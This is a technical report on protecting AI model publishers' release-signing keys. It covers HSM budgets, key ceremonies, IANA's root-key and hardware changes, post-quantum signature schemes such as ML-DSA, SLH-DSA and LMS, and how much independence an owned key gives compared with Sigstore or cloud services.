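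Fedora's *Pesign upgrades/reboots* describes how administrators reboot or upgrade the two machines that build Fedora's boot software. Each time, someone with the right access has to enter a passphrase and copy in a private key that identifies the machine to the signing server. Requiring a person makes a stolen machine harder to use, but an unplanned restart at night can stop signing until that person is awake.

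The CCAT astronomy team publishes its scripts, threat model and mistakes in *Certificate authority ceremonies*, and other small teams can learn from them. The team drew twelve lessons from its root ceremony on 29 April 2026, four of them about quirks in a single family of commands. It also found that the software had changed the label the team gave a key. Together with eMudhra's experience with near-identical labels, this is a good reason to identify keys by fingerprint and devices by serial number.

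Five days later the team moved its live service to the new HSM. It had planned for about five minutes of downtime, and its notes afterwards have a section headed "plumbing bugs that ate real hours". CCAT intends to replace its root about every ten years. By then the people who remember these bugs may have left, and the software will have changed, so whoever runs the next ceremony will have to rehearse it from scratch.

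### A yearly budget

The table illustrates the costs for a model publisher that makes 40 releases a year, holds two ceremonies and owns its hardware at two sites. The device price comes from Pelis. All other figures are assumptions, including a staff rate of $150 an hour, with overheads, and a working year of 1,800 hours.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSMs in use | Two for the root and two for online signing, $15,000 each, replaced every five years | $12,000 |
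| Spare HSM | One, on the same terms | $3,000 |
| Manufacturer's support | 20% of the purchase price of all five | $15,000 |
| Secure storage | Two sites at $6,000 each | $12,000 |
| Work on releases | 40 releases, three hours each | $18,000 |
| Ceremonies | Two, 136 hours each | $40,800 |
| Upkeep | A quarter of an engineer's year, 450 hours | $67,500 |
| Travel | Four people to each ceremony, $1,500 per person | $12,000 |
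| Outside audit | One a year | $40,000 |
| **Total** | | **$220,300** |

The three hours for each release allow an hour each for two approvers and the engineer who prepares it. The 136 hours for a ceremony allow eight people a half-day rehearsal and a full day for the ceremony itself, plus 40 hours for preparing the script and filing the records. Upkeep covers software updates, access reviews, log checks, backup tests and an occasional week of problems like Fedora's.

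Upkeep is the largest item, at 31% of the total. Staff time for upkeep, releases and ceremonies comes to $126,300, or 57%. The five devices and their support cost $30,000, or 14%. If the devices cost twice as much, staff time would still be half the total. The audit is the least certain figure, and at $80,000 it would be the largest item.

The first year would cost more. If two engineers spend three months building the signing service and writing the scripts, that adds 900 hours, or $135,000.

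A publisher that rented the online signer from a cloud provider would need two fewer devices and could probably manage with one ceremony a year. These changes would cut the total by about $38,000, and if upkeep also fell by half, the total would be roughly $148,000. The cloud provider's fee for one key is too small to affect these figures.

### Fixed costs and small publishers

A common view is that most of this cost is fixed, which makes it light for a large laboratory and heavy for a small one. The budget supports the first part. Only the $450 of work on each release depends on how many releases there are, so with $n$ releases a year, each one costs

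$$\frac{\$202{,}300}{n} + \$450$$

The cost per release is about $5,500 for 40 releases and about $51,000 for four. The $220,300 total for 40 releases is less than the $270,000 that one engineer costs at the assumed rate. A laboratory with a thousand employees at that rate would spend under 0.1% of its payroll on that total, while a team of five that made four releases would spend about 15%.

But a team of five has no reason to copy the large laboratory's arrangements. Suppose it buys three USB-sized HSMs at $700 each, keeps the spare and the backups in two bank boxes for $300 a year, and holds one ceremony a year with three people. If the ceremony takes 38 hours including preparation, the four releases take 12 hours and upkeep takes 60, the total is about $17,200, or 1.3% of payroll. Nearly all of that is staff time. The team has no outside audit, and nobody independent attends the ceremony.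 If two of the three people leave, the team may have to start again with new keys, as CalyxOS did.

A small team's main difficulty is skill. Its engineers would run the ceremony once a year, between other jobs, using software that took CCAT hours to get working. A large laboratory can hire someone who has run a ceremony before, but the specialists at eMudhra, whose whole business was managing keys, still wrote the faulty line and chose the wrong label.

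Spending more on audits wouldn't necessarily have helped eMudhra either, since two rounds of audits missed the fault. Two people could have compared the fingerprints of all 16 keys in about half an hour, for $150 at the budget's rate. A publisher with little money for outside help should spend it on having someone read the ceremony's scripts beforehand, as CalyxOS did, because an auditor who reviews the paperwork a year later may never look at the code.

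## Whether the hardware and the algorithm last as long as the key

A publisher that replaces its HSMs every five years will buy new ones at least once while users still pin the same root key. If the new devices belong to the same product line, staff can restore the key from a backup without users noticing. If the manufacturer has left the business, the key may be stuck in the old devices. Attackers can also break the signature algorithm before the hardware fails, and an HSM can't prevent that.

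### The end of a product line

In April 2023 IANA learned that the maker of the HSMs holding the DNS root key would stop producing them and offer no successor. IANA had chosen these devices, called Keypers, partly because no other viable model met FIPS 140-2 Level 4. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023), a Keyper cannot transfer a private key to another manufacturer's device.

A month earlier, IANA had announced that it would generate its next root key at the April ceremony, for use from about 2025 to 2029. It generated the key anyway, to keep its options open. It then bought spare Keypers and looked for a new manufacturer. According to its *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans*, IANA held back the new public key because it would probably abandon the key. Wessels and Arends (2026), who work at Verisign and ICANN, explain that IANA did abandon the key because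 it would have outlived the support for its hardware.

According to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement*, the next device had to enforce a quorum, support PKCS#11 and keep its keys through long periods in storage without external power. ICANN tested models from Thales and Utimaco and chose the Thales Luna USB HSM 7, mainly because it has a built-in display and can back up to a second dedicated device.

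The Luna was awaiting certification at Level 3, so ICANN had to relax its rule that the root key must stay in a Level 4 device. ICANN argued that Level 4 mainly adds sensors that detect a break-in even when the device is unplugged, and that these depend on a battery that can fail. ICANN would also respond the same way to a break-in at one of its sites whatever the device's level. The argument is reasonable for a device that is kept in a guarded safe nearly all the time, as a model publisher's root HSM would be.

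The new hardware also changed the ceremony. Staff had to create all the credentials for a Luna in one session, so the plan called for the Virginia site's officers and all seven recovery share holders to attend in person. Backups go only to a Luna backup device, so five share holders can now restore the key only with more Luna hardware. The previous product line was also locked, and ICANN expects to handle any future change of hardware the same way it handled this one, by creating a new key.

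ICANN had enough spare Keypers to keep using them for many years, but it didn't think it prudent to rely on devices without support. The spares did let it keep signing with the old key for three and a half years after the manufacturer's announcement.

### The switch of October 2026

According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, IANA generated the replacement key on 26 April 2024, added it to the DNS root on 11 January 2025, and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. The previous key had been signing for exactly eight years by then, although APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the intended life of a root key as five years.

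IANA spent most of this time waiting for users' systems to add the new key. Many do so automatically. The software that checks DNS answers adds a new root key to those it trusts after the key has appeared in the answers it receives, signed by the old key, for 30 days. Some systems also report which keys they trust. Wessels and Arends found that the share with the new key jumped in February 2025, 30 days after publication, and had passed 95% after about 500 days. About 3.5% still trusted the first root key, which IANA revoked in 2019.

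The switch caused few visible problems. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement of 15 October that the change had gone as planned. ICANN had heard of some affected systems and was still assessing whether the new key was the cause. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found two complaints on user forums. In one, mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer resolve signed domains, and messages piled up. In the other, an ASUS router's firmware contained only the old key. Nobody has counted the failures, and the 95% figure covers only systems that send reports.

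IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the DNS root on 22 March. Under ICANN's schedule, staff will then destroy the old key, the abandoned 2023 key and the Keypers at one site in the second quarter and at the other in the third. IANA would like to change the root key every three years, partly to keep software and procedures able to accept a new one.

A model publisher would find such a change harder. Unless it has adopted TUF or something similar, its users' programs have no rule for learning a new root automatically, and people who verify models offline send no reports. Even ICANN distrusts the reports it gets, and in *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) it recalls that reliance on the old key seemed to fall after the 2018 change and then slowly rose again. A publisher should therefore expect to run two roots side by side for years, and begin while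 the old HSMs still work, because the old key has to sign the new one.

### Keys that can leave the device

If IANA could have exported its key in wrapped form to another manufacturer's HSM, it could have changed the hardware without involving any users. But anyone who obtains both the wrapped copy of an exportable key and its wrapping key can use the key without the HSM. The transfer is also risky, as eMudhra found with its in-house script.

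A publisher has to decide at the ceremony whether the key can be exported, because PKCS#11 lets the owner make an exportable key non-exportable later, but not the reverse. The right choice depends mostly on how hard it is to get a new public key to users. A chip maker that has burned a root key into its products can't replace it, so it has a strong reason to allow export. A model publisher can send users a new public key, though slowly, so it has less need to accept the risk of allowing export.

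It can also avoid the choice by publishing two root keys from the start, held in HSMs from different manufacturers. Neither private key has to move between product lines, and a flaw like ROCA in one manufacturer's chips would leave the other root secure. But users who pin both roots will accept releases certified by either, so a thief needs to steal only one of the two keys.

None of this matters much for an online signer, because the root can certify another one elsewhere.

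### Forging a signature from the public key

The public key $Q = dG$ determines the private key $d$, so a release key is safe only as long as nobody can calculate $d$ from $Q$. On the P-256 curve, the best known method for an ordinary computer takes about $2^{128}$ steps.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that a large enough quantum computer could use to recover $d$ from $Q$, in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of the key's length. It could break RSA keys in much the same way. Nobody has built a quantum computer that large. A new mathematical shortcut would let ordinary computers break the keys too, possibly with less warning.

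The attacker would then have the HSM's private key and could sign a backdoored model without using the HSM. The publisher's custodians would not see this happen, and its signing log would have no entry. The model's hash is much less vulnerable, because the best known quantum attack still needs about $2^{128}$ steps to find an input with a given SHA-256 digest.

Signatures are less urgent than encryption in one respect. Spies can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a large quantum computer (The Hacker News, 2026). A forged signature is useful only while users still accept the key, so a publisher that retires its root key in time loses nothing. But IANA took almost two and a half years to replace a key, even with automatic updates, so a publisher that waits until a large quantum computer is announced will probably start too late.

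### Deadlines and warnings in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that requires US agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum algorithms. The order (White House, 2026) sets deadlines of 31 December 2030 for key exchange and 31 December 2031 for digital signatures. The previous target for the whole government was 2035.

National security systems follow separate rules (CNSA 2.0). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029.

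The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of those systems on 2 December 2026 to move faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports on a joint statement from the same day, in which the NSA and two other federal bodies warned that new findings by AI companies affect the security of some of today's cryptography but said they posed no immediate and widespread threat.

Matishak and Martin report that the NSA advises operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to sign software, though the NSA doesn't say that anyone has broken them. Systems that can't yet use the new algorithms may use larger versions of old ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. That wouldn't help a publisher that signs with Red Hat's version of the OMS tool, which accepts only elliptic-curve keys from an HSM. The NSA also warns that buyers who leave out quantum-resistant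 protection now may face "costly hardware replacement".

These rules don't bind model publishers, but a publisher that created a ten-year ECDSA root today would reach the government's deadline for signatures halfway through the key's life. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies which NIST standards must be phased out and which will replace them, and it treats code signing as a separate use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is less hurried and advises most users to take a measured approach.

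### The lattice results

The standard replacement for ECDSA is ML-DSA, which is based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and ML-DSA is secure as long as nobody can efficiently solve certain problems about short distances in it. Its designers used lattices with extra algebraic structure to keep the keys small.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research by one of its AI models that includes a faster quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. Anthropic sees no practical consequences for today's systems, but wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, concluded that the attack doesn't break ML-DSA, but expects the attack to improve.

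NIST (2026) assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. NIST chose those standards, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the outside panel agreed with it about the present. NIST also wants cryptographers to revisit their projections given what AI can now do. The NSA's guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged. Matishak and Martin couldn't establish whether the joint warning of 2 December referred to Anthropic's work.

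The new attack makes it less attractive to pin a release key to ML-DSA alone for ten years. It isn't a reason to stay with ECDSA, because the attack needs a quantum computer, and someone with a large one could break ECDSA outright.

One answer is to sign each manifest with both algorithms, so that an attacker has to break both. This works only if users' programs require two valid signatures. If a program accepts either one, an attacker needs to break only the weaker algorithm.

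### Four post-quantum schemes

A publisher can also choose SLH-DSA, LMS or XMSS, which don't use lattices and rely only on a hash function. Signing a manifest already depends on a hash function, so these schemes add no new kind of mathematical risk. The table gives sizes for common settings, derived from the published specifications.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Signatures per key | What would break it |
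|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (P-256) | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | No practical limit | A large quantum computer |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | No practical limit | A much better attack on structured lattices |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | No practical limit | A serious flaw in the hash function |
| LMS, height 10 | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | 1,024 | A serious flaw in the hash function, or using one position twice |
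| XMSS, height 10 | 68 bytes | 2,500 bytes | 1,024 | A serious flaw in the hash function, or using one position twice |

LMS and XMSS are called stateful because the signer has to remember how much of the key it has used.

### Why a stateful key can't repeat a position

Both schemes are built from keys that can safely sign only once. Suppose a signer wants to sign one number between 0 and 15. It picks two secret values, $x$ and $y$, hashes each of them 15 times and publishes the results. To sign the number $m$, it releases $x$ hashed $m$ times and $y$ hashed $15 - m$ times. The verifier completes the hashing and checks that both results match the published values.

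A signature on 3 contains $x$ hashed 3 times and $y$ hashed 12 times. To forge a signature on 5, an attacker can hash $x$ twice more but would also need $y$ hashed only 10 times. The forgery fails because nobody can run the hash function backwards.

Now suppose the signer uses the same secrets again to sign 11, and releases $x$ hashed 11 times and $y$ hashed 4 times. The attacker can combine the less-hashed value from each signature, $x$ hashed 3 times and $y$ hashed 4 times, and work forwards from there. That is enough to sign any number for which

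$$m \ge 3 \quad \text{and} \quad 15 - m \ge 4,$$

which means every number from 3 to 11. Real schemes split a digest into many small numbers and sign each in a similar way, so two signatures from one set of secrets can be enough to forge a third.

A key of height 10 contains $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets of one-time secrets, each with its own position at the bottom of a hash tree like the one in Sigstore's log. The top hash is the public key, and every signature includes ten neighbouring hashes that connect its position to the top. The HSM has to record that a position has been used before it releases the signature. At 40 releases a year, 1,024 signatures would last more than 25 years. A publisher that signed a build every night would run out in under three years.

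### Backup devices and subtrees

Ordinary backups are dangerous with a stateful key. If staff back up an HSM when it has used 100 positions and it fails after using 140, the restored copy will start again at position 101 and reuse 40 positions. Two HSMs with the same key at different sites have this problem all the time, because each would need an up-to-date record of the positions the other had used.

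NIST's 2020 standard for LMS and XMSS therefore forbids devices from exporting the private key. This rules out the encrypted copies that every ceremony described so far relies on.

The standard offers another way to survive the loss of a device, which is to give each HSM its own tree. One HSM generates a top tree, whose top hash becomes the public key that users pin. Every other HSM generates its own subtree, and the first HSM uses the top tree to sign that subtree's top hash. A release signature then includes one signature from the subtree and one from the top tree, so it is about twice as long.

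With a top tree of height 5, a publisher could certify 32 subtrees of 1,024 signatures each, for a total of 32,768 signatures. If a fire destroys one HSM, its unused positions are lost, but the others can keep signing without reusing any position it used. If the HSM with the top tree fails, nobody can add another subtree, so staff should certify several spare subtrees at the first ceremony and store the HSMs that hold them at different sites.

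SLH-DSA avoids the problem by using a tree so large that the signer can pick positions more or less at random, with keys at the bottom that tolerate an occasional repeat. The device doesn't need to track which positions it has used, so normal backups are safe. However, the signatures are longer, and each takes about two million hash computations at the settings in the table, which could take a small HSM a while. These drawbacks are acceptable for an offline root that signs a few certificates a year.

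SLH-DSA is therefore the better choice for most publishers' offline roots, where a mistake with positions would be very damaging and speed doesn't matter. ML-DSA suits the online signer, because the root can replace it if the doubts about lattices grow. A publisher that sells to operators of US national security systems may have to choose differently, because CNSA 2.0 has listed ML-DSA, LMS and XMSS for signing software but not SLH-DSA.

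### A few kilobytes beside 131 gigabytes

Long signatures are a burden in some systems. The first code that runs on a chip may have only a few kilobytes of memory, which is one reason firmware vendors took an early interest in LMS, whose keys are small and whose signatures are simple to verify.

The DNS has even less room for post-quantum signatures. ICANN tries to keep almost all answers from the root servers under 1,232 bytes, and the shortest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes. From the second quarter of 2027, ICANN will instead begin moving the root key from RSA to ECDSA on the P-256 curve, which a quantum computer could also break. It plans to publish the old and new keys together for about two years. To make room for both sets of signatures, Verisign will shorten its everyday RSA keys from 2,048 to 1,536 bits. Several commenters objected to the weaker keys, and ICANN replied that each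 one is exposed for only about 110 days.

A model publisher has no reason to copy this choice. Suppose it uses ML-DSA-65 at all three levels of its hierarchy. The signature file then needs three signatures and two public keys, apart from the manifest and some small fields:

$$3 \times 3{,}309 + 2 \times 1{,}952 = 13{,}831 \text{ bytes}$$

Using SLH-DSA-128s throughout brings the total to 23,632 bytes. The version of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue is 131.43 GB, about 9.5 million times the size of the ML-DSA signatures and keys. A disk that takes 19 minutes to read the model would read them in about a tenth of a millisecond.

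### What the devices and tools accept

HSM support for post-quantum signatures is still limited. Of the cloud services compared earlier, only AWS KMS signs with ML-DSA in hardware. Thales, Entrust and Utimaco have added ML-DSA to full-sized HSMs through firmware updates, but their support for the hash-based schemes is less uniform. CalyxOS's YubiHSM 2 supports only RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, and its owner can't update the firmware, so CalyxOS will need a new device and a new key to move to post-quantum signatures.

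A buyer should also ask whether an algorithm works in the device's certified mode. When ICANN examined the Luna in 2024, the device supported the elliptic-curve scheme Ed25519, but not in FIPS mode.

The signing tools are further behind. A quantum computer could break every kind of HSM key that Red Hat's version of the OMS tool accepts.

Red Hat has gone further with its Linux packages. Its planning ticket *Include PQC signing public key in default keyring* describes a new signing key with "a post-quantum part", due in early October 2025. This is probably release key 4, which Red Hat created that month. Engineers wanted to install the public key on customers' machines before signing anything with it, the order IANA followed. The ticket was still open in January 2026.

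Until the OMS tool supports post-quantum signatures, a publisher with a suitable HSM can use the manufacturer's software to make a second, post-quantum signature on each manifest and store it beside the model. It can do the same for models it has already released if it still trusts its copies of their manifests. It should do so before anyone can forge the old signatures, because after that users will need evidence that a manifest is older than the forgeries.

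## How much independence a publisher's own key gives

A publisher with its own HSM can sign a release without asking another company, which is one of the main reasons to buy an HSM. The value of this independence depends on who can stop the publisher from signing, who else could sign in its name, and whom a user has to contact to verify a model. The table compares four arrangements, including a private copy of Sigstore that the publisher runs.

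| Arrangement | Who can stop the publisher from signing? | Who else could sign in its name? | Whom must a user contact to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned HSM | No outside company, as long as the device works and its maker supports it | An insider or intruder who can use the HSM, or a thief with a backup and its wrapping key | Nobody, if the user has the public key |
| Cloud KMS | The cloud provider | Anyone who controls the cloud account, and possibly the provider's staff | Nobody, if the user has the public key |
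| Public Sigstore | The identity provider or Sigstore | Anyone who controls the publisher's login, the identity provider or Fulcio, though the public log should show it | Nobody, if the user has Sigstore's current keys |
| Private Sigstore | The identity provider, if an outside company runs it | Anyone who controls the identity provider or the publisher's own Fulcio | Nobody, if the user has the private instance's keys |

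### Running a private Sigstore

Red Hat's Trusted Artifact Signer is a private Sigstore that customers install on OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform. The customer gets its own certificate authority, log and TUF server. The computing costs little, since the log's database can start with two processor cores, 1 GB of memory and 5 GB of storage. For logins, the customer can run its own identity provider with Keycloak or rely on Google, Amazon, Microsoft or GitHub. If it relies on one of those companies, that company can still block its signing.

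The OMS tool works with private instances. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the publisher and its users each give the tool a configuration file with the instance's addresses and public keys.

However, a private instance brings back the long-lived keys that keyless signing is supposed to remove. Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Rotate your certificates and keys* covers replacing the keys for Fulcio, Rekor, the certificate log and the timestamping service. The publisher has to guard all of these keys, and outsiders can't watch for misuse unless the publisher opens its log to them.

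Users also need a safe way to get the instance's root file. In Red Hat's example, the verification program compares this file with a checksum, but the commands calculate the checksum from a copy on the same server. An attacker who controlled the server could replace the file, and the checksum would still match. SUSE, another Linux company, warns its customers that they could trust compromised keys, and tells them to ask the responsible team in their organisation how to get the real ones.

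### Signing during an outage

A publisher can sign with its own HSM even when every outside login service is down. With the public Sigstore, it can sign only when its identity provider, Fulcio and Rekor are all working. OpenSSF gives Sigstore's availability target as 99.5%, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. With that much downtime, a publisher that made 40 releases a year at random times would have one delayed about every five years.

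The outages on record are mostly short. Sigstore's *Rekor disruptions caused by Trillian issues* (2023) describes a disruption of about an hour on 20 December 2023. Sigstore's *Previous incidents* (2024) reports that a locked database table stopped Fulcio from issuing certificates on 8 August 2024 until an engineer intervened. Identity providers can also cause failures. In July 2025, GitLab's login tokens lacked some of the information that keyless signing needs, and signing failed in forked projects (copies of other people's projects) for about 18 hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in GitLab* (2025).

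Commercial signing services also fail. IsDown's *DigiCert one signatures are unavailable* (2026) lists a three-day incident at a service that signs through DigiCert, a large certificate authority. The incident began on a Friday, and signing may have recovered before the service closed the incident on Monday.

An outage at an ordinary certificate authority matters less than one at Fulcio, because a publisher contacts an ordinary authority only to get or renew a certificate. Google's authority for website certificates stopped issuing them for almost ten hours on 17 February 2026 (Google Trust Services' *Status Dashboard* (2026)), but websites with valid certificates could carry on as normal. A similar halt at Fulcio would block every new keyless signature.

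These few cases come from status pages, so they don't show how often such services fail. Owning the hardware doesn't guarantee better availability. Fedora couldn't sign new kernels in April 2026 because of a faulty smart card in its own server. A publisher that has spent months training a model can usually wait a day to sign it. An outage does more harm just after a key theft, when the publisher needs to re-sign every model in circulation.

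### Signing after an account suspension

Providers sometimes lock out legitimate developers. In 2026 Microsoft suspended the accounts that the developers of VeraCrypt (disk encryption) and WireGuard (private networking) needed to get Windows drivers signed. heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard* reports that this blocked updates, because current versions of Windows accept only signed drivers. VeraCrypt's developer, Mounir Idrassi, said Microsoft had given no warning, explanation or chance to appeal. A third project, Windscribe, said it had been trying to resolve the problem for over a month.

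Windows Central traces the suspensions to a rule that took effect in October 2025 and required partners to verify their accounts if they hadn't done so since April 2024. They had to provide an identity document matching the account's main contact, and those who missed the deadline or failed the check lost access (It's FOSS's *Microsoft Locked Out VeraCrypt, WireGuard, and Windscribe from Pushing Windows Updates*), so Microsoft apparently hadn't singled these developers out. After complaints spread online, a Microsoft executive promised to restore the VeraCrypt and WireGuard accounts.

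An HSM wouldn't have helped these developers, because Windows would have rejected drivers signed only with their own keys. Model publishers are in a better position, since users can tell the OMS tool to trust any key they like. A publisher that lost its cloud or login account could keep signing with its own HSM, although a hub could still remove its models.

A publisher that used the public Sigstore instance could switch to another account if its first one were suspended, but its users would see an unfamiliar name and have to find out whether it was genuine. A private instance with its own identity provider avoids this problem.

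### Disconnected users and lasting names

Users with the publisher's public key can verify models on a machine with no network connection. Sigstore offers much the same, because its signature files include proof of the log entry. When Sigstore took its log offline for maintenance, it noted in *Database migration* that people who verified offline wouldn't notice.

The remaining difference is how often the machine needs new keys. If Sigstore replaces Rekor's key, somebody has to carry the new public key into a closed network before users there can check models logged with that key. A publisher with its own offline root avoids this, because users keep the same root when the online signer changes.

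Owning a key also gives the publisher an identity that doesn't depend on where it builds or hosts its models. With Sigstore, an automated job's identity includes its address on the build platform, so users have to accept a new signer if the publisher moves from GitHub to GitLab. Even an identity from Google Cloud includes the name of the account's project.

A company can get a lasting signing identity from Sigstore if it controls both the email address and the login service (the identity provider). IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* shows this arrangement for Granite 4.2 and earlier, with the identity provider on IBM's own domain. This is harder for a small publisher, because it would have to run an identity provider that Sigstore accepts. The OMS tool's instructions list only Google, GitHub and Microsoft for developers who sign by hand.

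### Microsoft's signature on Linux boot loaders

Linux distributions guard their own boot keys, but most PCs start a distribution's first boot loader only because Microsoft signed it. PC makers install Microsoft's certificates in the firmware. With Secure Boot on, the firmware uses them to check this first boot loader, a small program called shim, which contains the distribution's own certificate. Shim then uses that certificate to check the next boot loader and the kernel. Fedora, for example, can therefore release a new kernel without Microsoft's signature, but it needs one for a new shim. Milnes shows users how to repeat these checks by hand, first with Microsoft's certificate and then with Fedora's.

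The 2011 certificate that Microsoft used to sign shim expired on 27 June 2026, three days after the certificate that authorises changes to the firmware's list of trusted certificates. Firmware doesn't check these expiry dates, so existing systems kept booting (AlmaLinux, 2026). But Microsoft now signs new shims only with a certificate from 2023, and a PC without that certificate will reject them.

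The Debian Wiki (2026) says Microsoft was very late in replacing its certificate. A common rule of thumb is to start replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which would have been around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the replacement in 2023 and began signing shims with it only in October 2025.

The distributions responded with shims that carry both signatures and start on PCs with either certificate. Red Hat released its version on 10 June, 17 days before the expiry. The distributions also had to help users add the new certificate to older PCs. Edge (2025), in *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration*, had warned that some PCs might need a firmware update that their makers would never provide.

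Adding the certificate can also cause problems. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* explains that some HP and Fujitsu machines block the update until they have newer firmware, because other machines failed to boot after it. The update also changes a measurement that some computers use to unlock encrypted disks automatically, so administrators have to prepare the encryption before they restart. But Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, warns in *Microsoft UEFI CA rotation* that from late 2026, systems without the new certificate may be unable to install any updates, including security fixes.

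According to the Debian Wiki, people who had replaced Microsoft's certificates with their own were unaffected. This is good evidence that independence can help, but they had to install their keys in every machine's firmware, which a company can do on computers it owns but a distribution can't do on millions of other people's machines.

Canonical also had a problem with the platform key for its virtual machines. This key normally authorises changes to the certificate lists, but somebody had deliberately discarded the private half after creating it. That prevented misuse, but it also meant nobody could use the key to approve the 2023 certificates. Canonical had to add code to the virtual machines' firmware that installs the certificates at startup. If a model publisher destroyed its root key after certifying a few signers, the problem would be harder to fix, because the publisher doesn't control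 the programs its users verify with.

### Rules for public certificate authorities

A publisher that gets its signing certificate from a public authority has to follow rules set by the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and software makers. Since June 2023, the rules have required publishers to keep code-signing keys in certified hardware, which can belong to a hosted service. The forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum life of a code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days, starting with those issued on 1 March 2026. DigiCert issues certificates for at most 459 days to avoid accidentally exceeding the limit.

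Over ten years, a publisher will need at least eight certificates instead of four. Microsoft proposed the change and was the only software maker to vote on it. Seven certificate authorities voted in favour and two abstained. Companies that only buy certificates had no vote.

Starting with Granite 5.0, IBM signs its models with a certificate that chains to a DigiCert root instead of using Sigstore. IBM doesn't explain the switch and still calls model signing experimental.

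IBM's verification command specifies DigiCert's root but not IBM, so a signature by another DigiCert customer could also pass. IBM therefore tells users to compare the certificate fingerprints that the tool displays with three printed on its website. If IBM's certificate is an ordinary code-signing one, IBM will have to replace it within 459 days and publish a new fingerprint. If IBM had its own offline root, users would not need to compare fingerprints.

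Short-lived certificates also make timestamps more important. Sigstore explains that without proof of when it signed, a publisher would have to keep re-signing its files as certificates expired. For models signed with an ordinary certificate, Red Hat lists the certificate chain as the only verification material in the signature file, so the publisher would have to add a trusted timestamp itself.

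### Getting the first public key

A publisher with its own HSM and root still has to get the public key to users, most of whom will download it from a website. Their browsers trust that site because a public certificate authority issued its certificate, and find it through a domain name that the publisher rents. Someone who took over the domain could give new users a false key.

Where a publisher posts its certificate or fingerprints also matters. NVIDIA serves its certificate from the same catalogue as its models. IBM posts its fingerprints on its own site, which better protects users who download Granite from a hub such as Hugging Face, because an attacker would have to change both sites. A publisher can go further by printing its root's fingerprint in customer contracts and product manuals, which an intruder on its website can't alter.

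### Which publishers gain the most

Independence matters most to publishers whose customers, such as defence agencies, keep models for years on closed networks. These customers can receive the root key in person and then verify every later release without contacting anyone.

A publisher's own key is also valuable if the publisher could lose its accounts because of sanctions or a dispute with a provider. All three login providers that the OMS tool lists for developers are American companies, so a publisher outside the United States may reasonably want a key that none of them can disable. However, none of the outages and suspensions described here involved a model publisher.

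A company that signs models only for its own servers can choose which keys those servers trust, so a private Sigstore or its own certificate authority would give it nearly complete independence. A small team that publishes through a hub gains much less, because it can wait out a short outage anyway, and if the hub closed its account, it would lose its usual way of reaching users even with the release key in its own HSM.
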